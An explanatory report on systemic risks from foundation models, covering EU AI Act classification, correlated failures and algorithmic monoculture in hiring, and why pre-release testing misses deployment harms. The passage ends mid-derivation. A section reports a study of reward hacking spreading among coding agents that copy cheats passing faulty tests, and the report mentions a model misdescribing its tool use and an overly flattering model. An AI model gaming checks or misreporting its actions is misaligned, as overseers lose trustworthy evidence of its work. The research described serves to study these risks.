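# Systemic Risk from Foundation Models and the Data Used to Assess It After Release

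## What is a systemic risk from a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can be used for many purposes. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. European Union law calls them general-purpose AI models. One such model may answer hundreds of millions of people and run inside thousands of products, so it can do harm that nobody would notice from a single conversation or product. A systemic risk is a risk of harm to a society, an economy or a whole sector, arising from a model's capabilities, its reach or the links between its users. Developers test for such risks before they release a model. After release, they can also use post-deployment data, which is information about the products that contain the model, how people use it, and the effects of that use.

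People use "systemic risk" to mean different things. Financial regulators used the term long before AI researchers did, for failures that spread from one institution to the next. In 2024, EU lawmakers applied it to AI in a wider sense that includes a single catastrophic misuse. The choice of meaning determines what an assessor has to measure.

### From developer to user

Developers first build a foundation model through pretraining, which is expensive because it requires large amounts of computing power, data and skilled labour. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, distinguish this from fine-tuning, in which a company trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, usually labelled dataset for a particular task. Many companies skip fine-tuning and instead send the model written instructions with each user's question.

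Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant in a pharmacy chain's app whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacy probably bought the assistant from a software company, the application provider, which wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the product catalogue. The software company pays for access to a model that a cloud company, the host, runs on its servers. The developer that trained the model may be another firm. The customer sees only the pharmacy's logo. In other products, one company does all of this. Google, for example, trains Gemini, runs it in its own data centres and builds it into its own search engine.

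The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the names EU law gives these parties. The developer is the "provider" of the model, the software company is a "downstream provider", and the pharmacy is a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. The customer is none of these because she uses the app privately. EU law has no separate term for the host, although much of the traffic passes through its machines.

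There are fewer companies towards the developer's end of the chain. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of customers grows. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards a few producers, or even one. Their market figures, from mid-2023, are out of date, but the cost argument does not depend on them. They also argued that if one model, or a small set, serves the whole economy, its weaknesses become weaknesses of the economy. They saw a benefit in concentration too, since a producer with few rivals is under less pressure to rush out a product and skimp on safety research.

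### The older meaning, from finance

In finance, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, note, the term typically describes the possible collapse of an entire financial system through interconnected failures. The simplest link is a loan. Say Bank B has assets of €100 billion and debts of €92 billion, which leaves €8 billion of capital to absorb losses. Among its assets is a €10 billion loan to Bank A. If A fails and repays nothing, B's assets fall to €90 billion, less than it owes, and B fails as well. B's own lenders then face the same arithmetic. The condition for the failure to pass along a link is

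exposure × (1 − share recovered) > capital of the lender.

If B recovers 40% of the loan, it loses €6 billion and survives, and the chain stops there.

Failures also spread between institutions that haven't lent to each other. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt, could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share. Frightened investors then withdrew money from other money-market funds. Banks that own the same kind of asset can also fail together, because when one sells in a hurry, the price drops and the others' holdings lose value.

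Financial regulators learned from this to consider a bank's position in the financial system as well as its soundness. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the world's largest banks on their size, their links to other institutions, how easily others could take over their services, their complexity and their cross-border business. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a very well-run bank can rank near the top.

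The analogy with AI is only partial, because the pharmacy's assistant and a hospital's appointment system are not linked by debt, and a breakdown in one does not harm the other. But if both run on the same model, they can give the same wrong answer or stop working in the same hour. Researchers call this correlated failure, and it is more like banks holding the same asset than a chain of loans.

### The definition in the EU's AI Act

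The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). It separately defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model, and it doesn't require a model to perform any particular task. Read strictly, it excludes the risks of an older, cheaper model that has fallen behind the most advanced ones, even if many businesses rely on it.

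The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' "reach", which the definition does not explain, or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a regulator need not wait for the harm to happen.

Finally, the definition includes the phrase "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the route from developer to user. If the model behind the pharmacy's assistant has learned a false rule about a drug interaction, the error can pass through every application provider that relies on the model and reach the products of pharmacies, insurers and clinics that have never dealt with one another. The phrase fits this case easily, but it fits less well when one person extracts weapon instructions from a chatbot, because that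 harm comes through a single user and needs no chain of businesses. In that case, the capability spreads along the chain, since every product built on the model may offer it to the next person who tries.

The Act is meant to cover both kinds of case. Recital 110, in its explanatory preamble, lists disruptions of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. It ends with the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community, which is close to the meaning of systemic risk in finance. It also states that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

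### How a model comes to be classified

The Act's heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways a model can enter this class, by meeting a compute threshold or by being designated.

The threshold is a presumption. If the training of a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication of two numbers. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model as

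operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learned from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With 120 billion parameters it would come to 1.08 × 10^25 and cross it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it has to make that case itself, and the Commission can reject it. The rule is attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before any customer has used the model. But the figure is a weak measure of systemic risk because it doesn't reflect who will later depend on the model.

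Designation can fill the gap. The Commission may classify a model that has capabilities *or an impact* equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
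- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
- its reach in the EU's internal market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption settles only one of seven criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page says the decision rests on an overall assessment of them all. Some commentators overstate the presumption by presenting it as a second threshold for systemic risk.

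The developer knows most of the items on this list by the day of release. The exceptions are the numbers of business users and end-users, which exist only after release, so the legal test itself includes a small amount of post-deployment data. These counts are rough because they can miss many users. The pharmacy may have a million customers, but they have registered with the pharmacy and not with the developer, so on a plain reading the developer could count the software company as one business user and the customers not at all. A firm that downloads an openly released model and runs it on its own machines may never register with anyone.

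The designation rule and the definition are also somewhat in tension. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model based on its impact, but Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission designated an ageing model only because it was popular, the developer could argue that the model doesn't meet the definition.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but all of this wording is still in force. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy dated 30 July, contains no changes to the definition of systemic risk, the 10^25 figure, or the criteria in Annex XIII. An online guide to the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of which concerns these provisions. The Commission can still change the threshold by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, and the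 Act requires it to do so when technical progress makes that necessary. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained its powers over their developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The risks that developers must look for

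Once a model is in the class, Article 55 obliges its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The Act leaves the list of risks to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Developers who sign it must always assess four:

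- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**: the model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence**: the model enables large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take important decisions.

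Signatories must also search for other systemic risks that their model may pose. Still, the choice of these four reflects a focus on what a model can do, or what someone can do with it. They do not include large-scale discrimination or the dependence of many businesses on one supplier, though Recital 110 names harmful bias and the disruption of critical sectors.

Academic work covers a much wider range of risks. Uuk and colleagues tried to collect everything that scholars had described as a systemic risk from AI. They tested two search strategies in three databases (Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein) and kept the one with the higher share of relevant titles, about 25% against 13%. It returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after duplicates were removed. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and resolved disagreements by discussion. This left 112 documents for a closer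 check, and 86 of those went into the review. The team read these quickly, using the Act's definition and examples as a guide, and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk.

The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The team listed them alphabetically and did not judge which are plausible or serious. It acknowledged that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, that it had chosen its keywords after only a brief look at the literature, and that fuller coding might change the categories.

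The taxonomy is a useful overview of what worries academics, but it cannot settle what "systemic" should mean. The search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk", so papers on any very large harm were included by design. The taxonomy lists algorithmic monoculture (the dominance of a few models), dependency on providers, centralised platforms and network interconnectivity among its 50 *sources* of risk, not among its categories. It therefore treats links between users as a way in which harm comes about, while its categories mostly name the thing harmed.

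### Very large harm, or harm through connection

The meaning of the term is disputed. Uuk and colleagues knowingly depart from financial usage and define systemic risk as large-scale risk to society, because they think the Act's definitions are likely to set precedents elsewhere. Under their definition, a weapon made with a model's help is clearly a systemic risk. A deliberately released pathogen, for example, would reach every sector and every country, however many customers the model had. Excluding such cases would make the definition tidier but leave out some of the worst outcomes.

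Others reserve "systemic" for harm that arises from interconnection and scale. Vipra and Korinek use "systemic risk" to mean the vulnerability that comes from running much of an economy on one model or a handful. One argument for this narrower use is that "catastrophic" already describes harms that are simply enormous. A better argument is that the two kinds of risk need different remedies. Strictly limiting what a model will explain about pathogens doesn't help a hospital whose systems all rely on the same supplier. Spreading customers over several suppliers would help the hospital, but it wouldn't stop a would-be poisoner and might even help them by giving them more models to try. A developer could test diligently for dangerous capabilities and report every result without ever asking how many clinics would have to close for the day if its service went down.

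A new and very powerful model might have five hundred business customers, while an older one, trained below the threshold, handles routine correspondence for fifteen thousand firms. The powerful model deserves the scrutiny under the broad meaning of systemic risk, but the older one deserves it under the financial meaning because so many firms depend on it, as they would on a large and cautious bank. The Act's systemic-risk rules apply automatically to the powerful model if its training passed 10^25 operations, but they apply to the older one only if the Commission designates it. The Act therefore covers both meanings, but automatic coverage is based on capability. That priority is defensible while the gravest dangers come from the newest models, but regulators have to look for dependence themselves because no developer has to notify them of it.

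Uuk and colleagues found that most of the risks described in their 86 documents were cumulative, such as a slow loss of trust in information or a gradual shift of economic power, so neither camp's preferred example is typical of the literature. These risks build up gradually, without a single failure that anyone could report.

Each meaning of systemic risk calls for different post-deployment data. For a weapon or a major cyberattack, the most relevant is usage data, which records what people ask a model to do and how it responds. Averages help little because one success is enough to cause the harm. An assessor needs to find rare attempts, check whether safeguards stopped them, and follow up individual cases. Incident data, which records harms and near misses, can then show which safeguards failed.

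Assessing interconnection first requires integration data: which products, sectors and regions have built in a model, how heavily they use it, and what they would fall back on without it. Banking regulators use similar data on who has lent to whom. Even a complete record of conversations would not provide this information, because a chat from one clinic does not show that nearby clinics depend on the same model. Records of past outages add some evidence of what happens when a shared model fails.

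To assess slow, cumulative harm, researchers need to repeat the same measurements of model use and its effects on people, firms or society over months or years. They also need a comparison with people or places that used the model less, because outcomes such as trust and employment change for many reasons.

Incident reports are the one kind of data that experts rate highly almost regardless of the risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists how effective 27 safety measures would be against four risks taken from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Between 70% and 91% agreed, depending on the risk, that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Respondents gave these opinions assuming the measure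 would be legally required and well run, and fewer than 8% of them worked in industry. The agreement is still notable because the four risks include both misuse that needs only one person and disruption through shared dependence.

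## How does wide use of one model create risks that single cases do not show?

Suppose five employers screen applicants with software, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable people. If the tools err independently, the chance that all five reject a suitable applicant is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If all five employers use one tool that always gives the same result for the same person, the chance is 1 in 10. The table shows the expected results if 100,000 suitable people apply to all five.

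| | Five independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate that each employer would measure | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | 40,951 | 10,000 |
| People with five wrongful rejections | 1 | 10,000 |

An auditor who checks one employer at a time finds 10% in both cases. The difference appears only when someone follows the same applicants across all five employers.

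Correlated failure of this kind is one of five ways wide use of a model creates risks no single user can see. A rare harm can also occur many times in total, many businesses can come to depend on one supplier, AI agents can pass bad behaviour to one another, and people's habits and skills can change slowly.

### Correlated failure

Correlation also makes the number of failures much less predictable. Let N systems each fail with probability p on a given day, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 when one failure gives no information about another and 1 when the systems always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever r is. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

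N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r].

The term N p(1 − p) is the variance of N independent failures. The rest comes from pairs of systems. Each of the N systems pairs with N − 1 others, and each of these N(N − 1) pairings adds r p(1 − p) to the variance.

For 1,000 systems with p = 0.01, the expected total is 10 failures a day. The standard deviation is about 3 at r = 0 and about 32 at r = 0.1. Because the total can't fall below zero, the larger spread means many days with few or no failures and a few days with very many. For example, there could be no failures on ten days out of eleven and 110 on the other. In that case, someone who watched for a week would have about an even chance of seeing no failures.

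Adding more systems doesn't average out correlated failures. If a million systems failed independently, with an average of 10,000 failures, the standard deviation would be about 100. With a correlation of r = 0.1 between failures, it would be about 31,000. Insurers face the same problem with floods, which is why floods are harder to cover than house fires.

Even the correlation doesn't show how bad the worst day can be. Suppose nine systems fail on an ordinary day and all 1,000 fail on one day in a thousand. The average and the correlation are almost the same as in the earlier pattern, but a total breakdown is now a real possibility. More generally, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that two groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model fails at once.

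### When a more accurate tool makes hiring worse

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock like a pest outbreak, and even when the shared algorithm is better than anything it replaces.

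In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that its rival can also use. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates, whose true order of merit is Ana, Ben, Cora, and an algorithm mistakenly ranks Cora above Ben. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires Ana and the second hires Cora. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it might have put Ben above Cora.

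The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the recruiters. Under the theorem's conditions, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm makes better hires on average with its own recruiters. At some higher level of accuracy, a firm facing that rival would expect equally good hires from the algorithm and from its recruiters. But its recruiters would make better hires on average if the rival also used recruiters, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate still, each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, yet both end up with worse hires on average than before the algorithm existed.

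The theorem proves only that this can happen. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it is better for everyone, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. Total quality falls by about 4% in an example with three candidates, and each firm's expected gain drops from about 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The loss in average quality is therefore a weaker reason for concern than the concentration of errors on the same people.

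### Do shared components produce the same rejections?

Companies rarely share an entire system. More often they share a part, such as training data or a foundation model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether that is enough to make different systems fail the same people. Their measure is

share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates.

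A value of 1 means that shared failures are as common as they would be by chance. In the hiring example, the five independent tools score 1, and the shared tool scores 0.1 ÷ 0.00001 = 10,000.

The first test used German loan records and American census answers to train small prediction models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one condition all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models trained on shared data generally failed the same individuals more often, although error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so a conventional check for group bias could miss it.

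The results for foundation models were mixed. The team built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the team expected. They suspected that the models trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of the one photograph collection. With RoBERTa, a language model, failures overlapped most when the team left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. This result may be relevant to the many companies that now leave a model unchanged and send it written instructions, but CLIP and RoBERTa are far smaller than current models.

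Data from real employers became available later. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics trained a classifier for each client, but 12 of the games were the same for every position. It also stored each applicant's results and reused them for applications over the next 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several employers.

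Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. By comparison, in an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, the rate of total rejection closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

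This is good evidence that a shared vendor makes rejections overlap in practice. It does not show that the rejections were wrong, because nobody can tell from the records how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The simulation suggests that the 4% were not hopeless candidates, since every applicant in the data would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model. The classifiers were also not foundation models, and a language model that reads CVs might behave differently.

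### How often different language models make the same mistake

Having employers buy from different developers helps only if the developers' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

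Researchers simulated a job market in which every employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may overstate the number of wrongful rejections.

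*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though for 98% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimated the number of independent opinions by dividing the number of models, N, by 1 + (N − 1)r, a factor from the variance formula in which r is the average correlation. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. The answer counted as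 correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors are probably on items where reasonable people disagree.

Mathematics problems have less disputable answers. Chen gave 330 of them to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that accounted for every pairwise correlation predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 cases, a few errors in the answer key would change the result noticeably.

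How much does a second developer help, then? For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and on 5% when the better model's errors all coincide with the other's. Researchers used simple classifiers to read judgements of true and false from the internal activity of 15 openly available models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. A hospital buying a second model as a safeguard would gain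 more from choosing an accurate one than from choosing one from a different family.

### The case for a shared model

A shared model may make fewer errors than the separate tools it replaces. If the five employers switched to a shared tool that wrongly rejected only 5%, wrongful rejections would fall from 50,000 to 25,000. But 5,000 people would now get five wrongful rejections, where before only one person did. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse the fifth rejection is than the first, and for someone who needs one job, it is much worse.

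In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the premise that more people end up with nothing. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people stay unemployed however the employers choose. After the first employer hires its favourite, the runner-up heads the second employer's list. The five-employer example leaves this out by assuming that each tool applies a fixed pass mark even if jobs stay empty. Kim and colleagues found further benefits when they simulated a market with fixed places. With one shared model, people who got jobs were more often at employers they preferred, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending out many applications also gave less of an advantage.

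This reply is strong when people compete for a fixed number of places. It is weaker for early screening, since pymetrics' negative recommendations came before any human looked at the application. It also doesn't apply to the pharmacy assistant, because giving one customer wrong advice about ibuprofen doesn't give another customer the right advice.

The other main argument for sharing is that it makes faults easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan note that when one algorithm determines outcomes, discrimination can be traced to it, whereas the combined effect of many algorithms is hard to untangle. A developer that discovers a false rule about a drug interaction can correct it once for every pharmacy. The pymetrics data partly supports this argument, because researchers could study 156 employers at once only because one vendor had all the records. But the vendor's own researchers had pooled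 all applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found such a gap against Black applicants in about 11% of the positions with enough data. A faulty update also reaches everyone at once, and a company running its own copy of a model may never install the correction.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one shared system, which would keep their variety. Kohli's result and the Colombian one suggest that the gain would be small for language models, because too few of their judgments are independent.

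### Rare harms at a large scale

A harm can go unnoticed even if failures are independent. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations about medicines. A pharmacy with 1,000 of these conversations a month would see its first case after more than eight years, on average, and would probably treat it as an isolated accident. If the model handled 100 million of these conversations a month across all its customers, it would cause about 1,000 cases a month. Each pharmacy would be right that the assistant almost never fails, but only someone with data from many pharmacies could see the pattern.

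### Dependence on one supplier

A model can also create systemic risk without making any mistakes. For example, ten hospitals might each have an appointment system that is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If they use ten unrelated suppliers, a hospital with a fault can send urgent patients to its neighbours. If they all use one supplier, all ten systems can go down at the same time, when no neighbour can help. Each hospital's outage record would look the same in both cases.

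A supplier can affect all its customers at once through an outage, but also by raising prices, changing its terms or withdrawing a product. In August 2022, a buyer acquired pymetrics. The sale did not necessarily harm anyone, but it let one new owner decide the future of a tool that employers in finance, manufacturing and warehousing had built into their hiring.

Vipra and Korinek expect such dependence to grow at the top end of the market because of the high fixed cost of training, the advantage of being first, and the scarcity of data, computing power and skilled people. They warn that a dominant developer could extend its power into the products built on its model, for instance by favouring its own applications over those of its customers. A hospital would then have fewer suppliers to switch to, even among companies that don't train models. They propose regulating the leading developers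 somewhat like public utilities, with standards for quality and equal access, and interoperability rules that would make switching easier. For models below the top level, they expect strong competition, partly from openly released models. Businesses that don't need the most capable model can therefore switch if they prepare in advance.

### Spread between interacting agents

AI agents are models that use tools and act with little human direction. They often read and build on each other's work, so one agent's failure can make another agent's failure more likely.

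In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

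Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

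To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the check had accepted it. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later when the honest agents stayed silent. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

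The last comparison doesn't prove cause and effect by itself, because agents in the same part of a network may have had other reasons to behave alike. The team experiments are stronger evidence because Vaid chose what each agent saw. The effect also depends on the task. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings worked best when they came early. In the networks, cheating reached 30% without warnings about the faulty test, but only 12% when the honest agents posted them. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the file showed that the check had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the file didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted.

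Every agent in the networks ran on the same model, so they all shared its weakness. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. A network of mixed models might therefore slow the spread, though Vaid didn't test one. It is also unclear whether some models are reliably immune. Other researchers cited by Vaid found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

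Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board, although it is unclear how strong the effect was. A developer that tested this OpenAI model one agent at a time would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%. To anticipate the higher rates, it would also have needed to know which agents would read each other's work after release.

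### Slow change in habits and skills

Wide use of a model can also erode the skills of the people who rely on it. Suppose pharmacists use the model to check for drug interactions, and each month 1% of those who can still do the check unaided lose the skill. No manager would notice a change that small from one month to the next, but after five years only 55% of the original group could still do the check. Even if the model had worked perfectly throughout, an outage would then do far more damage than in the first year.

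In hiring, for example, Pymetrics trained each client's classifier on how at least 50 of its current employees played the games, and the classifier then favoured applicants who played like them. If those applicants became the employees in the next round of training, the definition of a good candidate could narrow a little each time. Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture on most points but accept a related criticism, that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so employers learn less about unfamiliar ones who might have done well. With several algorithms, some employer would probably hire such people, and others could learn from the result.

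When every employer uses the same test, applicants may also adapt by practising for it, since that can help them more than becoming better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people also game separate tests, by concentrating on one employer, and that a shared test which averages many different measures would be harder to game. Whether a shared test increases gaming therefore depends on its design. To detect an increase, a researcher would have to compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work over several years. A widening gap would suggest that applicants were practising for the test rather than improving at the job.

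## Why is testing before release not enough?

Before release, developers give a model questions and tasks and check its responses. *Under the radar?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) describes two common methods. Benchmarking scores a model on a fixed set of questions so researchers can compare it with other models. In red teaming, people or programs attack the model to find flaws, for instance by trying to get weapon instructions from it. In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with human red-teamers and difficult requests from real conversations. It also checked that known tricks for getting round safeguards no longer worked, and ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

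Such tests are most useful for dangers that a developer can name in advance, and much less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve those estimates using old ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation with an older model after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

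Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays' estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The method also needs post-deployment data from an earlier model, so it gives little reason to do without such data.

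### Users, products and habits

A test can estimate how often a model fails at a task, but not how many people will use it for that task. On release day, the developer doesn't know whether ten thousand people or ten million will ask about their blood-pressure tablets. The developer also has to guess at unintended uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what they connect it to.

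Usage also shifts after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next. Part of that variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one month may not hold in the next.

The behaviour of the pharmacy's assistant is even harder to predict, because the software company has adapted the model to its own product. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even small changes to an application can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, and that fine-tuning may override its safety features. OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations left out traffic from business subscriptions and from other companies' products, so they did not cover assistants like the pharmacy's.

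Even within ChatGPT, a test can give inaccurate predictions if it differs from the live product. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the live product.

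A replayed conversation stops after one answer, so the user can't react to it. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments, but a few extra turns could not show how people's habits and skills change over months. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that some harms, such as those that follow job losses in critical industries, take time to develop. Tests can miss faster problems too. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it.

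### How often do very rare failures occur?

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

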